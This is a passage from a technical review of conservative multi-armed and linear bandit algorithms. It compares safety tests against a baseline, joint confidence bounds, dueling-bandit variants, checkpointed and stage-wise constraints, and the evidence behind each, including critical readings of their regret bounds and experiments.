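The proof has two cases. If the learner has played the baseline at most about 4L/Δ_0² times, those plays add at most about 4L/Δ_0 to the regret. If it has played the baseline more often, those plays provide enough data that U_0 is at most halfway from μ_0 to the best mean.

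The constant rises from 6 to 7 only because the proof's final step is loose. The proof's bounds for each arm are tight enough to keep the 6. With the interval widths doubled, as in the earlier correction, the constant is 8 in both theorems, but the term for learning the baseline grows to 16L/Δ_0.

For linear rewards, *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* also handles an unknown baseline without changing the order of the regret. Its algorithm for a known baseline ignores the rewards from baseline plays when it estimates the weights, but the version for an unknown baseline includes them. Baseline data covers only the directions in which the baseline's features vary, so even a lot of it may leave most of the weights uncertain.

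### Charging the same uncertainty twice

A simpler test bounds the two actions separately, taking the lower end of the proposed action's interval and subtracting (1−α) times the upper end of the baseline's. This can count the same uncertainty twice, as in Cheng's earlier example of two identical actions. If their common mean μ lies between ℓ and U, the test's lower bound on the change in the budget is ℓ − (1−α)U. The true change is αμ, which is at least αℓ, so the test's bound is lower than necessary by (1−α)(U−ℓ), or 0.18 in that example.

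A learner could make this mistake with the baseline itself. If the baseline's average is 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner can confirm with separate bounds that a baseline play is safe only once the interval extends less than 0.026 to either side. That takes about 26,000 plays with the narrower width function from the running example. Cheng calls rejecting the baseline for this reason an avoidable implementation error and values each baseline play at αℓ, or zero if ℓ is negative.

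The test in Theorem 5 avoids the problem for baseline plays by cancelling them against the requirement first. Little else cancels when the arms are separate, because the learner estimates each arm from different rewards. But if rewards are linear, an action and the baseline share most of their estimation error when their features are similar.

Cheng's joint bound therefore works with the difference directly. Let x(a) and x(b) be the feature vectors of the proposed action and the baseline, and define

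z(a) = x(a) − (1−α)x(b).

Playing a changes the budget by ⟨θ*, z(a)⟩. The smallest value of this change in the confidence ellipsoid, with θ̂, V and β playing the same roles as in CLUCB, is

joint bound = ⟨θ̂, z(a)⟩ − β‖z(a)‖,

where ‖v‖ = √(vᵀV⁻¹v) measures the uncertainty in direction v. Separate bounds subtract β(‖x(a)‖ + (1−α)‖x(b)‖) instead. Proposition 1 gives the exact penalty for using them:

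β(‖x(a)‖ + (1−α)‖x(b)‖ − ‖z(a)‖).

By the triangle inequality, this is never negative. For identical actions it equals (1−α)(U−ℓ), as above.

### Re-evaluating past decisions

The joint bound improves the value the learner gives to the next play. The learner can also apply it to all past plays together. Let Z be the sum of z over the actions played so far. The lower bound on the budget after playing a is then

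⟨θ̂, Z + z(a)⟩ − β‖Z + z(a)‖.

Each new reward changes θ̂ and V, so the learner revises its estimate of the value of every earlier decision without storing anything beyond the vector Z. The algorithm keeps an older bound whenever the revised one is worse.

Cheng tested these methods on simulated rewards with five features. The baseline always has the features (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a mean reward of 1. In each round, the learner also sees 32 candidates with features (1, ρu), where u is a random direction in the other four dimensions and ρ controls how much the candidates differ from the baseline. Each run starts with 20 past observations, either of varied actions or of only the baseline, followed by 200 rounds with α = δ = 0.05. Cheng ran each of the 36 settings 256 times.

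The table gives the share of rounds in which the learner played the baseline, for ρ = 0.15 and a noise level of 0.3.

| Safety test | Varied past data | Baseline-only past data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, past values fixed | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Separate bounds, past re-evaluated | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Joint bounds, past values fixed | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Joint bounds, past re-evaluated | 0.5% | 12.1% |

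All four learners choose the most promising candidate that passes their test. The comparison is slightly uneven because the separate test with re-evaluation uses only the current ellipsoid, while the joint test can also fall back on an older bound.

With varied past data, the joint bound matters most, as a rough calculation shows. The best possible candidate would add 0.14 to the budget. If the past data are evenly spread and the estimate is exactly right, the joint bound subtracts about 0.14 for uncertainty in the first round, while separate bounds subtract about 0.90. After all 200 rounds, separate bounds would still subtract at least about 0.28 per play, twice what the best candidate could add, so re-evaluating past plays with them helps little.

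When all past data come from the baseline, neither change is enough alone. The data contain no information about the four features that distinguish the candidates from the baseline, so even the joint bound subtracts about 0.70 at first. Unless the learner can revise that amount later, it has to play the baseline many times to offset it.

When the past data were varied, rewards improved along with the baseline share. The learner with separate bounds and fixed values achieved 14% of linear UCB's gain over the baseline. Joint bounds raised this to 91%, and re-evaluation to 99%. When the past data came only from the baseline, joint bounds with re-evaluation achieved 70% of the possible gain, compared with 4% or less for each of the other three methods.

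This setting favours joint bounds because the candidates closely resemble the baseline. But with ρ = 0.8, a noise level of 0.1 and baseline-only data, joint bounds with fixed values achieved only 11% of the gain, while separate bounds with re-evaluation achieved 75%. Joint bounds with re-evaluation achieved 78%. Cheng says that re-evaluation improves on fixed joint bounds in every setting shown, but with varied past data and a noise level of 0.1, the two methods' reported rewards are equal to three decimal places.

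No learner with a safety test broke the constraint in any setting. In the table's setting, linear UCB broke it in 16.4% of runs with baseline-only data.

The evidence is limited to a single-author preprint from September 2026 that uses only synthetic data, with exactly linear rewards and a known noise level. The runs are short, and separate bounds should lose less over longer runs as the confidence intervals shrink. The paper proves that the constraint holds in every round with probability at least 1−δ, but it gives no regret bound, so it doesn't show that the learner eventually stops returning to the baseline.

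### When the learner sees only preferences

In the dueling bandits described earlier, the learner sees only which of two items a user prefers. Deb and colleagues assume that each item x has an unknown utility f(x) and that the user prefers x to y with probability

σ(f(x) − f(y)), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

Items with utilities 0.6 and 0.5 produce the same choices as items with utilities 0.1 and 0, so the learner can't work out its total utility from any number of comparisons.

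Deb and colleagues use items whose utility is 1/2 plus a small variable part to prove the earlier result that a test copied from CLUCB can make regret grow in proportion to the length of the run. The constant 1/2 cancels in every comparison, so the data are always consistent with a constant of zero. For α = 0.1, the copied test never assigns a pair a value above 0.225, but the requirement is at least 0.45 per round. The learner must therefore fall back on the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, however long the run. It must do this even though every pair it could show is safe, because the baseline is always the worse of the two available items.

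The solution, which resembles Cheng's, is to bound the difference between each pair and the baseline, so that the unknown constant cancels. Deb and colleagues describe such a test for known baseline utilities, but their algorithms use a constraint that doesn't involve absolute utility.

An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item. The best item has a score of 1/2, and an item whose utility is lower by 1 has a score of about 0.27. The score for each round is the higher score of the two items shown, and the running total must be at least (1−α) times the baseline's total score.

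### Certifying safety through regret

The best item's score is known to be 1/2, so the learner can bound a pair's score by bounding its regret, which is how far the pair's average utility falls below the best item's. The curve σ has a slope of at most 1/4, so if a pair's regret is at most c, its better item scores at least 1/2 − c/4.

For linear utilities, the algorithm MaxInP-BC first removes items that are certainly worse than another item. It then proposes the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. That uncertainty gives a value c that bounds the regret of every remaining item. Suppose the baseline's score is 0.4 and α = 0.1, so the requirement is 0.36 per round. A pair with c = 1 counts for 0.25 and lowers the budget by 0.11. A round that includes the baseline adds 0.04, so the learner needs three such rounds before it can propose the pair. Once c falls below 0.56, the pair adds to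 the budget.

The sum of these c values also limits the total regret. It grows roughly as √t, while the allowance grows in proportion to t, so the fallbacks eventually end. Leaving out logarithms, the regret bound after T rounds is

d√T/κ + Δ_h d²/(κα s_l)²,

where d is the number of features, Δ_h the baseline's largest gap in utility and s_l its lowest possible score. The constant κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible utility differences, and it is small when some items almost always win. The part due to the constraint doesn't grow with T.

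For utilities that aren't linear, the algorithm BTIGW-BC uses an online regression method and certifies only the total. It uses the regression method's guarantee to calculate a bound G(t) on cumulative regret. A proposed pair earns a credit of 1/2 minus the round's requirement, and a fallback round earns α times the baseline's score. A proposed pair passes if the credits so far, including its own, add up to at least G(t)/4. Deb and colleagues prove that the algorithm is safe in every round with probability at least 1−δ. If the regression method's regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's regret does too, and the fallbacks eventually end.

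The baseline's scores and the assumed regression guarantee determine in advance when the learner falls back. The test doesn't use the observed preferences, so this schedule stays the same even if the items turn out to be easy to tell apart. BudgetFirst has a similar weakness, but here the fallback rounds also provide useful comparisons.

### The price in regret

Deb and colleagues ran each algorithm for 10,000 rounds on 50 simulated problems. The safety ratio is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's, averaged over the 50 runs.

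| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed loss α | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Lowest safety ratio, unconstrained | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Lowest safety ratio, conservative | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Conservative regret relative to unconstrained | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Baseline-only regret relative to conservative | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

The unconstrained learners were below the required ratio for about the first 100 rounds with linear utilities and the first 190 with general ones. The conservative learners stayed well above it. With general utilities, their average ratio never fell below 1, so on average they never used the loss they were allowed. However, the paper measures violations only on the average, so individual runs could have broken the constraint.

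The tuned widths mentioned earlier are much narrower than the proofs require. For linear utilities, the conservative algorithm used widths 5% as large. For general utilities, the limit G(t) as printed would have prevented all exploration, because by round 10,000 it would have required more than 7,000 credits, and 10,000 fallback rounds earn at most 100. The regret ratios therefore show what a tuned test can achieve, not how much regret the proven guarantee would add.

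The experiments also assume the learner has the baseline's exact score, but Deb and colleagues show that a range is enough. The test uses the upper end of the range to set the requirement and the lower end to credit fallback rounds. If the learner has only the baseline's largest possible gap, it can use s_l and 1/2 as the ends. The regret bound does not change, because the proof already uses these extremes.

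The number of fallbacks can still rise. In the example with a baseline score of 0.4, suppose the learner knows only that the baseline's utility is at most 1 below the best item's. The pair with c = 1 then lowers the certified budget by 0.20 instead of 0.11, and a fallback round adds 0.027 instead of 0.04. The learner therefore needs eight fallback rounds instead of three before it can show the pair. Every fallback comparison includes the baseline and so gives some information about its score, but Deb and colleagues leave estimating the score during the run to future work.

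## Constraints that need less estimation, or more

When the constraint applies to mean rewards in every round, the learner has to estimate a budget it can't observe. A constraint on received rewards removes most of this estimation, and one that applies only at occasional checkpoints gives the learner time to recover from losses. Estimation matters more if each round must be safe on its own, because the learner has no budget to offset its errors.

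### Rewards the learner has received

Du and colleagues, as described earlier, constrain the received total and assume that the baseline always pays exactly μ_0. If R is the total received from the other arms so far, their algorithm GenCB lets the learner explore in round t when

μ_0 T_0 + R ≥ (1−α) μ_0 t.

If the test passes, the learner plays the arm proposed by an ordinary bandit algorithm such as UCB. Otherwise it plays the baseline. The learner knows every number in this formula. The test counts the next reward as zero, because the proposed arm might return nothing. Unlike CUCB2's test, it has neither the martingale allowance for noise nor the proposed arm's lower bound. It also has no δ, because it uses no confidence interval that could fail.

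In the running example, the learner first explores after the usual nine baseline plays. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1. If the first new arm yields 1, the budget rises to 1.00, enough for two more exploratory plays even if both yield 0. If it yields 0, the budget falls back to zero and nine more baseline plays follow. CUCB would require nine more baseline plays in either case.

Noise still causes baseline plays, but only when the learner has had bad luck, whereas under the mean-reward constraint the learner sets aside an allowance for bad luck in every run. In the earlier calculation, when the better arm has 48 plays and each poor arm has 27, exploration has added 3.15 to the true budget, and the received total has a standard deviation of about 5.6. A run one standard deviation below average then needs 58 baseline plays to continue exploring, while CUCB has made about 1,150.

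The regret proof again looks at the last failed test. With UCB choosing the arms, the expected regret after n rounds is of order

H log n + [HΔ_0/(αμ_0(Δ_0+αμ_0))] × log²(H/(αμ_0(Δ_0+αμ_0))),

where H is the sum of 1/Δ_i over the suboptimal arms. The second term is the regret from baseline plays, and it doesn't grow with n. It is not small, however. In the running example it comes to about 11,600 before constants.

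Du and colleagues list this bound next to CUCB's, but the two algorithms satisfy different constraints, so comparing the bounds can't show which algorithm is better. The same problem affects their experiments, which used up to 144 arms with rewards of 0 or 1. GenCB had much less regret than CUCB because it played the baseline less often. The experiments didn't include CUCB2, so part of the difference may come from CUCB's loose bounds rather than the change of constraint.

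### What this constraint protects against, and what it assumes

This constraint also protects against bad luck, while the constraint on mean rewards protects only against bad arms. The difference matters to a company that must pay its bills from actual revenue.

The guarantee also implies the constraint in expectation. At any fixed round, the total reward received and the sum of the chosen arms' means have the same expected value, so if the total received never falls below the required level, the expected sum of means can't either. When the baseline's reward is constant and known, a learner can therefore meet the constraint in expectation without confidence bounds in its safety test. It can't meet the high-probability constraint on means this way, because a run of high rewards from a poor arm can hide a negative true budget.

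The learner can be certain of meeting the constraint only if it knows the minimum reward. Normally distributed noise has no minimum, so one play could break the constraint however large the budget. A lower minimum also makes the learner wait longer before trying something new. If a new page design could lose up to 1 through refunds, the learner would need a budget of 1.45 before trying it, which takes 29 baseline plays instead of nine.

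Du and colleagues allow the baseline's reward to vary within a known interval. In that case, its lowest possible reward must be at least (1−α)μ_0 for the constraint to hold as written. Otherwise, playing the baseline could break the constraint in round 1.

The method also extends to a score that penalises fluctuations: ρ times the average reward, minus the variance of the rewards. The learner can calculate this score exactly from its past rewards. But switching between arms adds variance, so the guarantee requires αρμ_0 to exceed 2. In the running example, ρ must therefore exceed 40. With ρ that large, a difference of 0.00625 in average reward changes the score by more than the largest variance that rewards between 0 and 1 can have, so the guarantee applies only when variance hardly affects the score. Some of the experiments use ρ = 10, which is too low for the guarantee at every α tested.

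### When rewards follow no fixed distribution

For adversarial bandits, Wu and colleagues had already used the same test that GenCB uses. In this setting, an opponent who knows the learner's strategy, but can't predict its random choices, can choose any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. Arms therefore have no fixed means, so the constraint has to apply to the rewards the learner receives. The baseline still gives a constant reward of μ_0.

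The learner runs a standard adversarial algorithm whenever the test passes. Suppose that with probability at least 1−δ, this algorithm's regret after t rounds is at most B_t, for every t. The proof then has three steps.

1. In its exploratory rounds, the learner earns at least what the baseline would have paid, minus the regret bound. Before its last baseline play, in round τ, it has therefore received at least μ_0(τ−1) − B_τ in total.
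2. The test failed in round τ, so this total is below (1−α)μ_0 τ. Together these give αμ_0 τ < B_τ + μ_0.
3. B_τ grows roughly as √τ, so the inequality fails for large τ. If t_0 is the last round in which it can hold, the learner plays no baseline after t_0, and its regret is at most t_0 + B_n.

With an algorithm by Gergely Neu, this adds regret of order KL²/(αμ_0)², ignoring a factor of log K, where L = log(4n²/δ). The error probability δ affects only the regret bound, since the safety test holds with certainty.

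For arms with fixed means, the extra regret was of order KL/(αμ_0). The number of baseline plays could also be of order 1/(αμ_0)², but only when the baseline was nearly the best arm, so each play added little regret. An opponent who chooses the rewards can make each of those plays add a lot of regret. Suppose α = 0.1 and every alternative gives no reward for a long time. The learner can then explore in only one round out of ten, so if one arm suddenly starts giving a reward of 1 in every round, the learner misses most of that arm's rewards at first.

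This example doesn't prove that the larger penalty is necessary. Wu and colleagues leave open whether it comes from their algorithm, their analysis or the problem. The constants in their bound are also very large. For the running example's K, μ_0 and α, with n = 10,000 and δ = 1/n, the penalty is over 90 million, although the regret can't exceed 10,000.

### Checking the total every T rounds

Garcelon and colleagues study a constraint on mean rewards that applies only after rounds T, 2T, 3T and so on, because a manager may look at the results only every few days. Between these checkpoints, the learner can fall below the required level if it can recover in time by playing the baseline.

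For a baseline with a constant mean, an arm J passes the test in round t if

max{R − W(S), 0} + μ_0 T_0 + λ_J + αμ_0(kT − t) ≥ (1−α) μ_0 t,

where kT is the next checkpoint, and W(S) is the martingale allowance after S exploratory plays. The term αμ_0(kT − t) is new. It is the amount that the learner would add to its budget by playing the baseline in all the remaining rounds before the checkpoint.

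With T = 100 in the running example, the learner can explore in each of the first ten rounds, even if it counts every new arm at zero. If those plays earn nothing, the remaining 90 baseline plays bring the total exactly to the required minimum. CUCB also allows ten exploratory plays in 100 rounds when it counts every new arm at zero, but it makes the tenth in round 100. In general, the learner can explore in all of the first αT rounds, so it gets its data much earlier than CUCB does.

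### When the extra regret vanishes

As in the earlier limits on baseline plays, the possible shortfall from exploration first grows and then shrinks. If the free rounds last long enough, the learner is past the worst point before any test can fail. The theorem for this algorithm, CLUCB2T, makes this precise for linear rewards. With c = √λB + σ as before, and once αT exceeds a threshold C_b, the extra regret is at most of order

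(Δ_0/(αμ_0)) × max{dc√(αT log(αTD²/(λδ))) + μ_0 − (αμ_0/2)αT, 0}.

The extra regret vanishes when the negative term is at least as large as the sum of the other two. Ignoring logarithms, this requires T to be of order d²c²/(α³μ_0²). The threshold C_b is of order d²/(αμ_0)², ignoring logarithms and the noise constants.

This doesn't contradict the worst-case lower bound, which applies even if the constraint is checked only at the end of the run. A run long enough to contain such an interval is also long enough for ordinary exploration to dominate that bound.

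The constants make the theorem a poor guide to choosing T. If the four alternatives of the running example are treated as a linear problem with d = 4 and δ = 1/10,000, the constants in the proof require T to be at least about 11 billion. In the idealised calculation, where every average equals its true mean, a T of about 2,200 is enough to remove all baseline plays.

In experiments, Garcelon and colleagues found a benefit at much shorter checking intervals than the theorem requires. They tested 15 intervals T between 1 and 20,000 rounds, in runs of 20,000 rounds with rewards of 0 or 1. The difference in regret between their algorithm and unconstrained UCB shrank as T grew. Some difference remained even with a single check at the end, because the algorithm could still reject the UCB arm based on its pessimistic estimates.

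They also tested T = 5,000, 10,000 and 12,000 on the joke ratings, in runs of 100,000 rounds. As T grew and checks became rarer, the regret approached that of linear UCB. The learner's true budget, like linear UCB's, was negative at first, until the learner had to return to the baseline as the checkpoint approached.

The learner must know when the next check is due. If the intervals vary but have a known minimum length, Garcelon and colleagues suggest using that minimum as T. If the lengths are random with a known distribution, the learner can use a length that an interval is very likely to exceed, but the risk of an early check adds up over many intervals. If a check can come at any time, the learner has to meet the constraint in every round.

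### When every round must be safe

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) uses the stage-wise constraint, which applies to the mean reward of each action. Uncertainty about an action can therefore exclude it directly.

With separate arms, this can make learning impossible. In the running example, an arm needs a lower bound of at least 0.45 before its first play, so the learner plays the baseline forever, even though the better arm would be safe.

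Linear rewards provide a way out if the learner can choose actions close to the baseline. For this reason, Moradipari and colleagues assume a convex set of actions, meaning that the learner can also play any mixture of two available actions. As in CLUCB, the learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible weight vectors around its estimate θ̂. An action with features x belongs to the estimated safe set if

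⟨θ̂, x⟩ − β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≥ (1−α) × the baseline's reward.

Every action in this set is safe as long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights. At first the set may be empty or leave out the best action, so the learner begins with a perturbed baseline action,

x = (1−ρ)x_b + ρζ,

where x_b is the baseline's feature vector and ζ is a random vector of length 1. If the true weight vector has length at most B, this action's mean reward is at least (1−ρ)μ_0 − ρB. Choosing ρ = αμ_0/(B+μ_0) makes that minimum exactly (1−α)μ_0. In one of their simulations, μ_0 = 0.5, B = 1 and α = 0.2, so ρ is 1/15 and the minimum is 0.4. The learner uses the permitted loss in the same round to gather information.

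The learner keeps playing perturbed baseline actions until the smallest eigenvalue of V, which measures the data in the least explored direction, reaches (2Dβ/(Δ_l+αμ_0))². D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors, and Δ_l, which can be zero, is a known lower limit on the baseline's gap. Reaching this threshold guarantees that the best action is in the safe set. The learner then picks from the safe set, either by the UCB rule (SCLUCB) or by Thompson sampling (SCLTS), which draws a random weight vector near the estimate and plays the best safe action for it.

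### The regret of stage-wise safety

Over n rounds, SCLUCB's regret is of order d√n log n, and SCLTS's is of order √n log^{3/2} n if d is fixed. These orders match those of the same methods without a constraint, because the learner plays perturbed baseline actions only on the order of log n times.

That number can grow as 1/α⁴ when Δ_l is zero, so halving α can multiply the bound by 16. The perturbation is proportional to α, so the information from each play is proportional to α². The information required grows as 1/α², because a smaller α leaves less room for error around the baseline's reward.

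The simulation with α = 0.2 probably used a looser condition than the printed one. Under the printed condition, with two features and λ = 1, the learner would need more than 30,000 perturbed plays before it could use the safe set. Yet Moradipari and colleagues describe it moving to better actions in a plot of the first 3,000 rounds. A looser condition wouldn't affect safety, which depends only on the safe set, but the regret proof wouldn't cover the simulated algorithm.

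If the learner doesn't know the baseline's reward, it compares the lower confidence bound on the action's reward with (1−α) times the upper confidence bound on the baseline's. This multiplies the leading term in the bound on perturbed plays by about (2−α)², or 3.6 at α = 0.1. Using separate bounds also counts shared uncertainty twice, which a joint bound like Cheng's would avoid.

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* applies the UCB version to a network of N agents. All agents play the same action, but each observes a reward based on its own weights. The goal and the constraint use the average of these weights. After each choice, the agents repeat the action for several rounds while they exchange estimates with their neighbours. The stated regret is of order

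(d/√N)√n × (1 + log(Nn)/√log(1/|λ_2|)),

ignoring other logarithmic factors, where |λ_2| is smaller for better-connected networks.

The factor 1/√N doesn't follow from the paper's own bound. Averaging over agents reduces only the noise term in the size of the ellipsoid. The other two terms, √λB + D/√λ, don't depend on N and can never add up to less than 2√(BD). In the paper's simulations they add up to about 3.5, while the noise term is below 0.06 even for one agent. The measured errors in the estimated weights also level off:

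| Agents | Estimation error after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00326 |
| 10 | 0.00106 |
| 100 | 0.000554 |
| 1,000 | 0.000517 |

If the error scaled as 1/√N, it would fall by a factor of about 3.2 in every row. The first tenfold increase in N reduces it by nearly that factor, but the last reduces it by only 7%.

### Who bears the risk

A user can't choose a constraint by comparing regret bounds, because each bound assumes a different guarantee. The choice depends on which losses matter and who would suffer them.

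| Constraint | What the learner must estimate | When an error matters | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received total, every round | Nothing for the safety test, if rewards have a known minimum | Never for safety | People affected by a single bad round |
| Mean total, every T rounds | The value of past plays and of the next one | At the next checkpoint | The owner, who must cover losses until then |
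| Mean reward of each action | The value of the action before playing it | Immediately | The owner and users, through random variation in outcomes |

With checkpoints, the learner can fall below the required total as long as it catches up by the next checkpoint. At α = 0.1 and T = 1,000, it can spend the first 100 rounds on arms that yield no reward, which leaves it 45 below the required total, as much as the baseline earns in 90 rounds. If the company stops the experiment at that point, it never recovers the loss.

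In a clinical trial, a constraint on the total would allow one patient in ten to receive a useless treatment if the other nine received the standard one. A stage-wise constraint prevents this by limiting each patient's expected loss. That loss can still be as high as α, and a patient can still have a bad outcome by chance, so Moradipari and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they say that experimentation does no harm to any single patient.

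The multi-agent version protects individuals less, because its constraint applies to the network's average. With two agents and a required mean of 0.45, an action that yields a reward of 0.9 at one agent and 0.1 at the other is safe, even if the baseline would have given the second agent's users 0.5.
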